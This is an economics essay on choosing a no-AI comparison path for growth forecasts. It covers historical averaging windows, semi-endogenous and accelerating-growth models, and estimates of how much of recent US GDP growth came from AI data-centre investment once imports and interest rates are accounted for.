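Suppose that one forecaster extends the typical medium-run rate of 2.0 percent from 2025 to 2050, while another uses the typical long-run rate of 1.7 percent. If GDP is 100 in 2025, the first forecaster's economy reaches 164.1 and the second's 152.4. The first is 7.6 percent larger:

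(1.020 ÷ 1.017)^25 = 1.076

Karger and colleagues report a Penn Wharton Budget Model estimate that AI will contribute 1.5 percent of GDP in 2035 and 3.7 percent in 2075. Switching between two ordinary baselines changes projected GDP in 2050 by twice the 2075 estimate.

How much the baseline growth rate matters depends on how the forecaster obtains the path with AI. Some models calculate AI's contribution to growth and add it to the baseline. In such a model, if AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year, GDP in 2050 is about 13 percent above the baseline whether baseline growth is 1.7 or 2.0 percent.

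A forecaster who predicts total growth separately from the baseline has a bigger problem. The median forecast in the survey by Karger and colleagues is growth of 2.5 percent a year. If that rate holds until 2050, GDP will be 13 percent higher than under the 2.0 percent baseline and 22 percent higher than under the 1.7 percent baseline. Switching to the lower baseline therefore increases the estimated gap by two thirds, even though the forecast of the economy with AI is the same.

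Small errors in projected growth also matter to governments. CSIS, citing CBO's sensitivity analysis, says that a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth changes the cumulative federal deficit by roughly $300 billion over ten years. By that estimate, CBO's AI adjustment changes projected borrowing by about $300 billion.

### Which years to average

The past growth rate that a forecaster projects forward depends on which years the average covers. American productivity growth has varied so much that some period supports almost any reasonable baseline. The table projects growth over the same 25 years using different averages of labour productivity growth from American Action Forum and CSIS. It assumes that the slowest average, from 2013 to 2019, corresponds to GDP growth of 1.7 percent, and that three quarters of any difference in productivity growth carries over to the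 whole economy.

| Years averaged | Productivity growth per year | GDP in 2050, compared with the 2013–2019 average |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2019 | 1.3% | – |
| 1987–1995 | 1.5% | 4% higher |
| Since 1948 | 2.2% | 18% higher |
| Since 2022 | 2.4% | 22% higher |

Extrapolating from the years since 2022 is the riskiest choice. CSIS argues that the recent pickup in productivity growth comes mostly from fewer hours worked, not from faster output growth. Firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, and have since let that surplus shrink. If CSIS is right, the faster productivity growth will end once the surplus is gone. Carollo and colleagues also think the causes of the pickup probably predate the spread of generative AI, but this doesn't show whether those causes will last.

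A no-AI path should project the pickup forward only if it had a lasting cause unrelated to AI. The path should exclude the pickup if AI caused it or if it was a temporary adjustment in the labour market.

But dropping only the good years would bias the average downwards. If firms held on to surplus workers in 2020 and 2021, productivity in those years was unusually low, and the later increase was partly a recovery. An average should include both the slump and the recovery, so economists prefer to measure from one business-cycle peak to the next.

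CBO's 25-year window is long enough to cover several recessions, but its average can still change when unusual years drop out. A window that ends in 2025 begins in 2001, towards the end of the productivity boom that came with the internet. Suppose that TFP grew one point a year faster than normal from 2001 to 2004. With equal weights, those four years add 0.16 points to the average. By 2029 they will have left the window, and the projected growth rate will have fallen by 0.16 points, more than CBO's whole adjustment for AI, even if nothing about the economy has changed.

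Starting in 1948 avoids this problem by including the whole post-war period, but that period had highways, jet travel, and the spread of electrical appliances and computers. Projecting its average growth forward without AI requires the strong assumption that other inventions of similar importance will arrive. A forecaster who thinks AI is the next invention of that kind should use a lower rate for the comparison path. For a projection 25 years ahead, showing the result for two or three historical windows is more useful than picking one.

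### Ranges from statistics and from experts

A single projected growth rate doesn't show how uncertain the projection is. CBO estimates a two-thirds chance that real GDP will grow between 0.5 and 3.9 percent in 2026. For longer periods, it gives ranges for nominal GDP, which includes inflation. It estimates a two-thirds chance that nominal growth will average between 3.7 and 6.0 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2026, and between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036.

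The second range is as wide as the first, even though it covers ten more years. If each year's surprise were independent of the last, good and bad years would partly cancel, and the second range would be only a little over half as wide. The equal widths make sense if some surprises last, so that a disappointing year is also a sign of slower growth to come.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let growth in each year equal a trend plus a random surprise with a standard deviation of σ, and let the trend itself drift, with yearly changes that have a standard deviation of τ. The uncertainty about average growth over the next H years is then roughly:

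variance = σ²/H + τ²H/3

Over longer horizons, yearly fluctuations in growth matter less to the average, while drift in the trend matters more. Suppose that yearly growth fluctuates around its trend with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the trend is fixed, the standard deviation of average growth is 0.63 points over ten years and 0.37 over thirty. If the trend also drifts up or down by 0.2 points in a typical year, the standard deviation is 0.73 points over both periods. An error of 0.73 points a year for thirty years leaves GDP about 25 percent above the central path or 20 percent below it.

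Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson estimate this kind of lasting change in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (2022), using GDP per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. Their model has a common world trend, and each country moves towards or away from it at its own speed, sometimes so slowly that a century is too short to see any convergence. Because data from all the countries help estimate the trend, the forecast ranges are narrower than they would be if each country were modelled alone, but they are still very wide at a horizon of 100 years.

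The model treats changes in growth as part of an ongoing process and assumes that future changes will resemble those since 1900, so a forecaster does not have to predict when the trend will next break. Because the data end before generative AI, the forecasts include no direct effect from it. But the data do cover a century in which electricity, cars and computers changed the economy. The upper part of the forecast range therefore allows for new technologies as important as those, and AI could be one of them.

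*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) combines a statistical model with a survey of experts. Its median forecast is that world GDP per person will grow by 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the distribution is roughly normal, there is a two-thirds chance that growth will be between 1.0 and 3.2 percent a year. GDP per person in 2100 would be 2.4 times its 2010 level at the lower rate and 17 times at the higher rate.

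Their statistical model also estimates lasting changes from past growth, whereas the experts could imagine breaks with no precedent, including a collapse in growth or a wave of automation. Any high upper estimates that experts gave because of AI describe a world with AI, and the published distribution does not separate them from the rest. Subtracting 0.1 points from the median, as with CBO's projection, would not remove them. A forecaster who wants a range without AI would have to ask the experts again and tell them to assume that AI stops improving.

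## Projecting a century without AI

Few official projections reach past 2060, so a forecaster who wants to extend the comparison path into the next century needs a theory of long-run growth. Some economists expect growth to stay steady or slow down because the number of researchers cannot keep rising as it has. Others think growth has sped up over the past ten thousand years and could speed up again. Davidson assigned probabilities to both.

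### Growth that depends on research

The simplest long projection extends the recent past. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, puts average growth in US GDP per person since 1820 at 1.7 percent a year. Davidson looked at models that economists use to project world output to 2100. Most combine labour, capital and technology much as the official projections do, and assume that technology improves at a constant rate. They typically project growth in output per person of 1 to 3 percent a year. But these models assume the pace of technological progress, so they are not evidence about whether it will last.

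Semi-endogenous growth theory, which Charles Jones set out in 1995 and Korinek and colleagues build into their model, tries to explain that pace. It starts from an idea production function:

new ideas per year = θ × S^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology. S is research input, roughly the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if researchers have already found the easy ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

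g = θ × S^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, the denominator rises as ideas accumulate, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Growth stays constant only if the numerator rises as fast as the denominator. If research input grows at rate n, the numerator grows at λ × n and the denominator at (1−φ) × g. Setting these equal gives the long-run growth rate:

g = λ × n ÷ (1−φ)

Long-run growth is therefore proportional to growth in research input. An economy that wants steady growth needs ever more researchers.

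Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb looked for this pattern in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research productivity by dividing growth rates by the effective number of researchers. For the US economy as a whole, it fell by about 5 percent a year, or by half every 13 years. They found declines in individual industries too. Doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

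Growth held up because research input rose quickly. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), John Fernald and Charles Jones asked how long that could continue. They attribute more than three quarters of growth since 1950 to rising education and a rising share of people working in research. Neither can rise forever, and growth of 2 percent a year would fall to 0.5 percent if it lost three quarters of its sources. Fernald and Jones add that China, India and other emerging economies could keep the world's supply of researchers growing fast for a few more decades, so the slowdown may come late.

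To see how growth would fade, suppose that output per worker rises in proportion to the stock of ideas, that λ is 1, and that 1−φ is 3. Research input must then grow by 5 percent a year for output per worker to grow by 1.67 percent a year, the rate in Korinek and colleagues' economy without AI. The table shows what happens if research input switches to a different growth rate today and keeps it for a century.

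| Yearly change in research input | Output per worker after 100 years | Growth of output per worker in year 100 | Total output, if the workforce changes at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5% | 5.3 times today's | 1.67% | – |
| +0.5% | 2.0 times | 0.37% | 3.2 times today's |
| None | 1.8 times | 0.28% | 1.8 times |
| −0.5% | 1.7 times | 0.20% | 1.0 times |

Most of the loss comes from the end of rapid growth in research. Output per worker within a century then depends little on whether research input grows slowly, stays constant or shrinks, though total output depends on it a great deal.

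Over longer periods, it matters a great deal whether research input grows or shrinks. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones worked out what happens if fertility stays below replacement and the population shrinks indefinitely. Each generation has fewer researchers, so the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling, and living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears. With the numbers in the table's last row, output per worker never exceeds 2.2 times today's level, whereas even slow growth in research input would let it rise without limit.

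#### Doubts about the slowdown

Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth in output per person stayed fairly steady. This seems at first to contradict the theory, but in Fernald and Jones's accounting, a rising share of researchers has made up for slower population growth since 1950. American firms also use ideas from abroad, so the number of researchers worldwide matters more than the number in any one country.

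Economists have looked for theories in which growth stays constant without an ever-growing number of researchers. In the idea production function, this requires φ to equal exactly 1. Growth fades if φ is slightly lower and speeds up without limit if it is slightly higher. Davidson found that most theories of constant growth rely on a similar coincidence. One exception is a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto, in which new firms keep growth from accelerating by spreading research spending more thinly. Davidson doubts this model because it requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, whereas many markets have become more concentrated. He thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of the past century. Because the United Nations projects much slower population growth, he expects growth per person to slow too, unless AI prevents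 it.

### Growth that rises with the size of the economy

Researchers who expect acceleration look at a much longer record. In the data Davidson cites, growth in world output first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took more than six thousand years, and the second took about five hundred.

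In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) uses a simple example to explain why a larger economy might grow faster. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. People now have four times as much to reinvest, so in the next generation every input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. The acceleration comes from technology, because everyone can use the same idea at once.

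A short equation captures this pattern, with y for world output and s for a constant:

growth rate = s × y^B

If B is zero, growth is constant. If B is positive, growth rises with the size of the economy. Roodman's estimate of B is 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent and the next doubling takes about a third less time. For an economy that starts at 3 percent growth, the first doubling takes 19 years, the second 13 and the third 9. The intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 61 years. In general:

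years until output is infinite = 1 ÷ (B × current growth rate)

Infinite output is impossible, so the equation must stop working before then. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues applied it to world population and, apparently in jest, predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

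#### Fitting the equation to twelve thousand years

Earlier researchers mostly drew a smooth curve through the data. Roodman added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention changes the path of output from then on. In one simulated history output explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it has not exploded by the year 5000. He then chose the values of B and the other parameters that made the actual record most probable. That record runs from $1.6 billion of world output in 10,000 BCE to about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars.

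Roodman had hoped that the shocks would make infinite output possible but avoidable. But in the fitted model, starting from 2019, the probability that output never explodes is only about 1 in 10^69. The median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and the median year in which growth first passes 30 percent a year is 2043. The 1 in 10^69 figure accounts for the shocks but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong, so it is almost useless for judging how likely an explosion really is.

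#### Hanson's growth modes

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson described the same history as a series of growth modes, each with its own constant growth rate. In his model, world output is a sum of exponential curves. A faster curve starts out too small to notice in the total, then overtakes the slower ones and raises the growth rate of the whole economy. The main jumps in the growth rate came with farming and industry.

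Hanson used the size and timing of past jumps in economic growth to project the next one. He tentatively suggested a new growth mode by 2100 in which the world economy doubles every two weeks or less. That would be about 150 times faster than the six-year doubling time that the industrial economy is already moving towards in his preferred model. But with only two or three earlier jumps, he could not establish that they follow a pattern. Even without a new mode, a six-year doubling time implies growth of about 12 percent a year, whereas world output grew by about 3.5 percent a year in the two decades after he published the model.

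### Testing the case for acceleration

#### Ancient data

Roodman estimates output in 10,000 BCE by multiplying an estimated 4 million people by $400 a year, a standard estimate of subsistence income. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so early output estimates depend mostly on population estimates. Historians can draw on censuses from ancient China and Rome, but they have much less evidence for earlier periods.

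The uncertainty matters because quite different histories fit the same data. Davidson considers one in which output grew at a slow, constant rate from 10,000 BCE to 1500, and the rate then rose to a faster one over the next four centuries. In that history the growth rate rose only once, so there is no long acceleration to extrapolate.

Michael Kremer found evidence for the acceleration theory that does not depend on ancient output figures. He compared five regions that had no contact with one another after the last ice age: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that started with more people should have developed better technology. The ranking by technology in 1500 matched the ranking by initial population exactly, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. However, Eurasia had more plants and animals suitable for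 farming, which could explain its lead. The test is therefore suggestive at best.

Roodman tested his model by fitting it only to data up to 1700 and simulating the years to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. When he repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, using all the earlier data each time, output was again above the 90th percentile. The industrial revolution was too sudden for a model of smooth acceleration, which supports the idea of a one-time break.

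#### The recent slowdown

Since 1990 the errors have gone the other way, with all four data points well below the middle of the simulated range. Davidson finds that world growth has been below such models' predictions since about 1960, and that growth per person in the richest countries has been below them since about 1900.

Roodman's model treats this shortfall as random and assumes that growth will rebound immediately. Its median prediction for growth in 2019 was 7.1 percent, roughly twice the actual rate. By the formula above, the economy would reach infinite size in 26 years if it were growing at 7.1 percent and in 52 years at 3.5 percent, so assuming an immediate rebound cuts the estimated time about in half.

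Davidson built another model that starts from actual recent growth. He divided history into periods in which output rose by 60 percent and recorded how much the growth rate changed from one period to the next. To project forward, he drew randomly from those changes, giving recent ones more weight. The median date for 30 percent growth moved from 2043 to 2093, and the chance that it never arrives rose to 15 percent.

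The weights are a matter of judgement. Davidson gave an observation from 1820 about half the weight of one from 2000. Cutting the 1820 weight to an eighth would delay the median by roughly another 80 years. He considers such a steep discount unreasonable for a century-long forecast, but someone who thinks modern economies work differently from farming societies might prefer it.

#### Population feedback

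A more basic objection is that the cause of past acceleration is gone. Before about 1880, more output meant more food, which supported more people, who produced more ideas. Then, during the demographic transition, families in richer countries had fewer children as incomes rose, so more output now mainly makes people richer rather than increasing the population.

The idea production function can account for both periods, even if ideas are equally hard to find in each. In the earlier numerical example, each 1 percent improvement in technology requires 3 percent more research input to keep ideas growing at the same rate. Suppose that in a farming society, crowding on the land lowers output per person by a quarter of a percent for each 1 percent increase in population. A 1 percent improvement in technology can then support 4 percent more people at the old standard of living. If research input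 rises with population, it grows by more than the required 3 percent, and growth speeds up. If families stop having more children, the extra researchers do not appear and growth slows.

The demographic transition is a more likely reason for the end of accelerating growth than a sharp steepening of diminishing returns to research in the twentieth century. Davidson examined whether steeper diminishing returns could have ended the acceleration by themselves, using several growth models. With the returns to research that economists have observed, growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept responding to output. Without that response, acceleration would have ended even if research had been much easier. The conclusion depends on the models being roughly right.

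AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* similarly concludes that a slowdown seems likely because population growth falls at high levels of development, but that machines able to substitute for human labour might change this.

### Putting probabilities on the views

Expert forecasts strongly favour ordinary growth. In the survey by Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus discussed in the previous section, no expert gave even a 10 percent chance that output per person would grow by more than 6 percent a year on average to 2100. Davidson takes this result seriously but sees weaknesses in the survey. The researchers showed respondents growth rates from 1900 to 2000 and nothing earlier, and did not ask about explosive growth. Respondents rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average.

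Statistical models give even lower odds. In two that Davidson reviewed, 30 percent growth is more than 25 standard deviations from the average. But both models assume that growth always returns to a constant long-run average, which nearly rules out acceleration before any data are considered.

Davidson therefore built his own estimate from separate judgements. He gave a 45 percent chance that by 2080 developers will build a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do any job a top human worker could do remotely. If they do, he gave an 80 percent chance that AI would tend to produce explosive growth and a 75 percent chance that no unexpected bottleneck would stop it. Multiplying the three gives 27 percent. He then added a small chance of explosive growth without such AI and rounded the total to 30 percent.

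In the same exercise, he also gives a forecast for a world without a virtual worker, which is closer to a comparison path. The table shows it beside his overall forecast. The percentages in the middle column add up to more than 100 because he rounded them.

| Growth of world output per person before 2100 | All futures | Futures without a virtual worker |
|---|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | 30% | 2% |
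| Above 5% for more than twenty years, but never explosive | 8% | – |
| Between 1.5% and 5% | 25% | 34% |
| Below 1.5% | 40% | 64% |

Even the right-hand column includes some AI. Davidson started with a 75 percent chance of slow growth, in line with his confidence in semi-endogenous theory, then subtracted 10 points because weaker AI might still speed growth up. For a path with no AI at all, those 10 points should return to slow growth, making it about three times as likely as steady growth. He warns that his numbers are not robust, and that on another day he might put the overall probability of explosive growth as low as 15 percent or as high as 60.

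Ajeya Cotra, then Davidson's colleague, used a simpler comparison in her "biological anchors" forecast, which estimates when developers will be able to afford the computing power needed for transformative AI. According to Davidson, she defined transformative AI as AI that drives growth in world output to about 20 to 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the current rate, which implies ordinary growth of 2 to 3 percent. She put the probability of transformative AI at about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100.

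Today's growth rate is a reasonable benchmark for 2050, but it is less suitable for 2100 if growth without AI is going to slow. If growth without AI fell to 1 percent and AI raised it to 10 percent, the economy would grow ten times as fast as it otherwise would, but at only half the rate needed to meet Cotra's threshold.

### Whether an accelerating path can leave out AI

Roodman considers AI the most plausible source of another economic explosion, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that AI could restart the increasing returns behind past acceleration. If they are right, Roodman's curve already includes AI's effect on growth. A researcher who used it as the no-AI path could find almost no gap between that path and the actual economy, however much AI contributed.

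One could reply that the historical pattern does not depend on any particular invention. Nobody in 1600 could have predicted steam engines and factories, and a world without AI might find some other route to faster growth. Davidson mentions brain emulation (running copies of human minds on computers), genetic engineering and artificial wombs, which could all increase the number or ability of minds producing ideas. A forecaster who relies on brain emulation has to explain why it doesn't count as AI. The other two involve raising children, who take decades to become researchers, so neither is likely to produce explosive growth soon. Davidson's 2 percent covers all such routes, including unknown ones, and he thinks 5 to 10 percent would also be reasonable.

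Even a 2 percent chance of explosive growth without AI can distort a comparison based on average outcomes. Ten years of growth at 30 percent a year multiplies output almost fourteenfold, so a 2 percent chance of such a decade raises expected output at its end by more than a fifth, while the median barely moves. It is clearer to use a median path and state the chance of explosive growth without AI separately.

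The evidence favours slowing growth over steady growth for that median path. Semi-endogenous theory explains both the steady growth of the past century and the end of the earlier acceleration, and it uses population projections, which are more reliable than any estimate of output in 5000 BCE. But the timing of the slowdown is uncertain because emerging economies could supply more researchers for decades, so projections should include steady growth as an alternative.

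The choice of baseline without AI changes the estimated gap even more over a century than it did for 2050. Suppose AI raises output per worker to ten times today's level in a hundred years. On the steady path in the earlier example, output per worker reaches 5.3 times today's level without AI, so AI makes workers 89 percent more productive. If research input grows by only 0.5 percent a year without AI, the same forecast implies that AI makes workers more than 400 percent more productive.

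## Removing AI from today's growth figures

Every comparison path starts from recent data, which for the United States already include an AI boom. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. To estimate how fast the economy would have grown without the boom, economists have mostly started by adding up such spending. Their estimates of AI's share of 2025 growth range from "basically zero" to 92 percent.

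### Adding up the investment

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. How much a category of spending contributes to growth depends on its size and on how fast it grows:

contribution to growth = category's share of GDP × category's growth rate

If computer purchases are 2 percent of GDP and rise by 50 percent in a year, they contribute one percentage point.

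The 92 percent also comes from Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. In September 2025 he calculated that the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent in the first half of that year without the contributions of data centres and information-processing technology (Fortune, 2025).

Businesses were rushing to import goods before new tariffs took effect in that half-year, which distorted growth and probably made AI look more important than it was, according to Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. AI's share of growth also depends on how fast everything else grows. A contribution of 1.1 percentage points is 92 percent of growth if GDP grows by 1.2 percent, but only half if GDP grows by 2.2 percent, as it did in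 2025 as a whole.

Economists also disagree about which spending to count, because the national accounts have no category for AI. In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, Rubinton and Patro (2026) attributed 39 percent of growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related investment. According to the Richmond Fed, they count four categories: information-processing equipment, software, research and development, and data-centre construction. Rubinton thinks 39 percent is probably the maximum, because some of that software, equipment and research has nothing to do with AI.

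Another approach is to count only spending above an older trend, which excludes the office computers that firms would have bought anyway. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* estimates that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was 0.2 to 0.3 percent larger than it would have been if spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment had followed its 2011–2022 trend. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, estimated 0.5 percent for the same quarter using the same kind of comparison, but they also included software, research and power construction.

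### Subtracting imports

An American company that spends $100 million on a data centre adds $100 million to investment. If $75 million of that pays for equipment from abroad, imports rise by $75 million and GDP rises by only $25 million. Statisticians subtract the imports to cancel the $75 million they already counted as investment, so the foreign equipment does not make the American economy smaller.

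Imports matter far more for AI than for most spending because companies such as Nvidia make many of their chips in Asia. In the first quarter of 2026, GDP grew at an annual rate of 2 percent. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, calculated that computer spending contributed 1.7 percentage points of that growth before subtracting imports and 0.4 points after, according to *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy*, a Wall Street Journal column carried by Hindustan Times.

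Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports a higher net figure for the same quarter from Federal Reserve Board economists Paul Soto, Mason Thieu and Jeffrey Allen. They put AI's contribution at about 0.73 points of 2.1 percent growth, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. Their estimate also covers software, data-centre buildings and power infrastructure, and American firms produce much more of these at home.

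Joseph Politano, a newsletter writer, estimates a net contribution of 0.2 points for 2025 as a whole. Joseph Briggs and his colleagues at Goldman Sachs gave the estimate of "basically zero". The economist Menzie Chinn similarly finds that technology investment and imports of computers and chips roughly cancelled out in most recent quarters (*“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP*, Econbrowser, 2026).

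| Estimate | Period | Spending counted | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman's 2025 sum | First half of 2025 | Data centres and information technology, before imports | 92% |
| Rubinton and Patro | First nine months of 2025 | Four broad categories | 39% |
| Politano | 2025 | AI-related spending, after imports | 9% |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | AI investment, after imports | "Basically zero" |
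| Tedeschi | First quarter of 2026 | Computers, before imports | 85% |
| Tedeschi | First quarter of 2026 | Computers, after imports | 20% |
| Soto, Thieu and Allen | First quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, buildings and power, after imports | 35% |

The investment and import figures have to cover the same goods. Some imported computers end up in offices or homes, so subtracting all computer imports from data-centre spending alone makes AI's contribution look too small. Politano also points out that economists rarely subtract imports when they calculate a single sector's contribution. His estimate of 0.2 points for AI is therefore not comparable with the usual figures for other categories, such as consumer spending, which still include imported cars and clothes.

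### What would have happened instead

Like growth accounting, this subtraction assumes that the resources used for AI would otherwise have been idle. Furman himself warned about this in an interview reposted as Buyside Digest's *Half Of U.S. Growth Is Just Data Centers & AI*, where he separated a "mechanical accounting exercise" from the question of how the world would have been different without data centres. Fortune reports that in 2025 he guessed that lower interest rates and cheaper electricity would have produced enough growth elsewhere to replace about half of what AI contributed. By that guess, if AI contributed 1.1 percentage points of 1.2 percent growth, the economy would have grown by about 0.65 percent without the boom, rather than the 0.1 percent that subtraction gives.

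Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, has said that data centres need construction workers and energy that other industries also use, according to UA.News' *Goolsbee says AI data centers are overheating the economy*. Because unemployment is low, some of the builders leave other projects. Mint's *The AI boom is transforming the American economy beyond recognition* reports that annualised spending on data-centre construction rose by $21.5 billion in the year to June 2026, while all other private construction fell by $101.6 billion. Data centres are very unlikely to have caused all of that fall, but the accounting method assumes that they caused none of it.

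Lower interest rates would also have supported housebuilding. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised its rate for the first time in more than three years. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* that many Fed officials blame the data-centre boom for faster price increases, although energy prices and tariffs have also pushed up inflation.

The stock market has the opposite effect on the estimate. AI has made shareholders richer, and counting data centres misses what they spend from those gains. According to Mint, household wealth rose by $13 trillion in the year to early 2026, mostly because of stocks, and people spend a few cents of each extra dollar. If AI accounted for two fifths of that gain and people spend 3 cents per dollar, consumption rises by $156 billion, or about 0.5 percent of GDP. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics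 also estimates roughly 0.5 points of growth in 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. His firm puts the contribution of AI investment at only 0.3 points.

### Furman's simulation

Furman estimated these effects together using FRB/US, the model that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasts and policy analysis since 1996. Its 284 equations cover households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets. Its builders estimated about 60 of them from decades of data.

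He compared the actual economy with one in which spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. Spending began to exceed that trend in mid-2024, and by the third quarter of 2026 the excess had reached 1.3 percent of GDP. He assumed that 75 percent of the excess went on imports, with import shares of about 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and 10 percent for construction.

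In the simulation, the Federal Reserve adjusts interest rates gradually as inflation and the output gap (actual minus potential output) change, and housing and other investment respond to those rates. People form expectations from past patterns in the data, so nobody in the model sees what AI can do, expects an economic boom and spends more today. A second run adds the rise in the stock market that accompanied the AI boom.

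| Simulation | Effect on GDP | Effect on the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data centres and stock-market gains | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Data centres alone, end of 2028, if the boom holds at 1.6% of GDP | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Data centres alone, end of 2028, if it grows by a further 0.5% of GDP a year | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

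Imports explain most of the first result. Furman assumes that companies import 75 percent of the equipment and buildings, which leaves a quarter of the 1.3 percent, or 0.33 percent of GDP, as domestic production. This is almost the same as the simulated effect, so the extra spending by people who earn money from the boom and the investment lost to higher interest rates roughly cancel out. If the import share were 85 percent, the effect would be about 0.2 percent. Furman thinks the true share could well be higher than he assumed.

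These are effects on the level of GDP, not on annual growth. *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*, in International Business Times UK, reports that Furman put the boom's contribution to growth at 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, which readers could easily mistake for an annual rate. If the 0.6 percent built up evenly from mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2026, the boom added a little under 0.3 points a year to growth. An economy that grew by 2.2 percent a year with the boom would have grown by about 1.9 percent without it.

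Furman's simulation estimates only the effect on demand. It excludes any productivity gain from using AI and any extra output from the data centres themselves. It also leaves out the boom in software and research spending. Furman describes the model as a plausible baseline and would prefer an answer based on several methods.

His own data suggest that the boom may have displaced more investment than the model implies. Private investment other than data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. If the boom caused half of that fall, and American firms would have produced most of what the missing investment would have bought, the loss would cancel the direct contribution of the data centres. But tariffs and weak demand for offices could also explain much of the fall, and these causes are hard to separate while they are all acting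 at once.

The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* estimates that AI investment and stock-market wealth together contribute more than a percentage point to growth. It leaves open how much of the investment is spent on imports, so the investment part of that estimate could shrink considerably. Furman's lower figure seems more reliable because he accounts for both imports and the response of interest rates.

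A world in which the AI boom never happened also differs from one in which it ends tomorrow, though the FRB/US model treats the two almost symmetrically. If the investment boom stopped and the AI stock gains disappeared, growth in the model would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, well short of a recession. However, a real bust would leave behind debts and half-finished buildings. The economist Jared Bernstein worries that opaque borrowing could make the bust worse. That risk wouldn't exist if the boom had never happened, because nobody would have borrowed the money.

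### Whether productivity has already risen

For a comparison path that runs ten years or more, AI's effect on productivity matters more than its effect on demand. The central bank can offset extra demand within a few years, but higher productivity raises how much the economy can produce. American productivity growth has picked up since about when ChatGPT was released, and researchers disagree about how much of the increase to remove.

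Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board trace most of the pickup to causes that predate generative AI. They find that investment in data centres has risen steeply, raising the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to push up headline inflation. But most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and its effects on employment are small and mixed. They still think large and lasting productivity gains are likely later, as more data centres open and firms learn to use the technology.

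Economists at the Kansas City Fed are more open to a link with AI. They note that labour productivity rose further above its pre-pandemic trend between the third quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2025, as generative AI tools became widely available. But OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, two months after that third quarter ended. They also fit the trend to 2010–2019, when productivity grew unusually slowly, so even a return to ordinary growth would lift productivity above it.

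In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas wrote that gains from AI were not yet visible in aggregate statistics, but he saw signs of them after a large upward revision to the data in early 2026. Carollo and colleagues completed most of their analysis that June and still found little. The head of the St. Louis Fed takes a position between the two. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?*, he calls AI a plausible contributor to the productivity gains since 2023 but probably not the only one.

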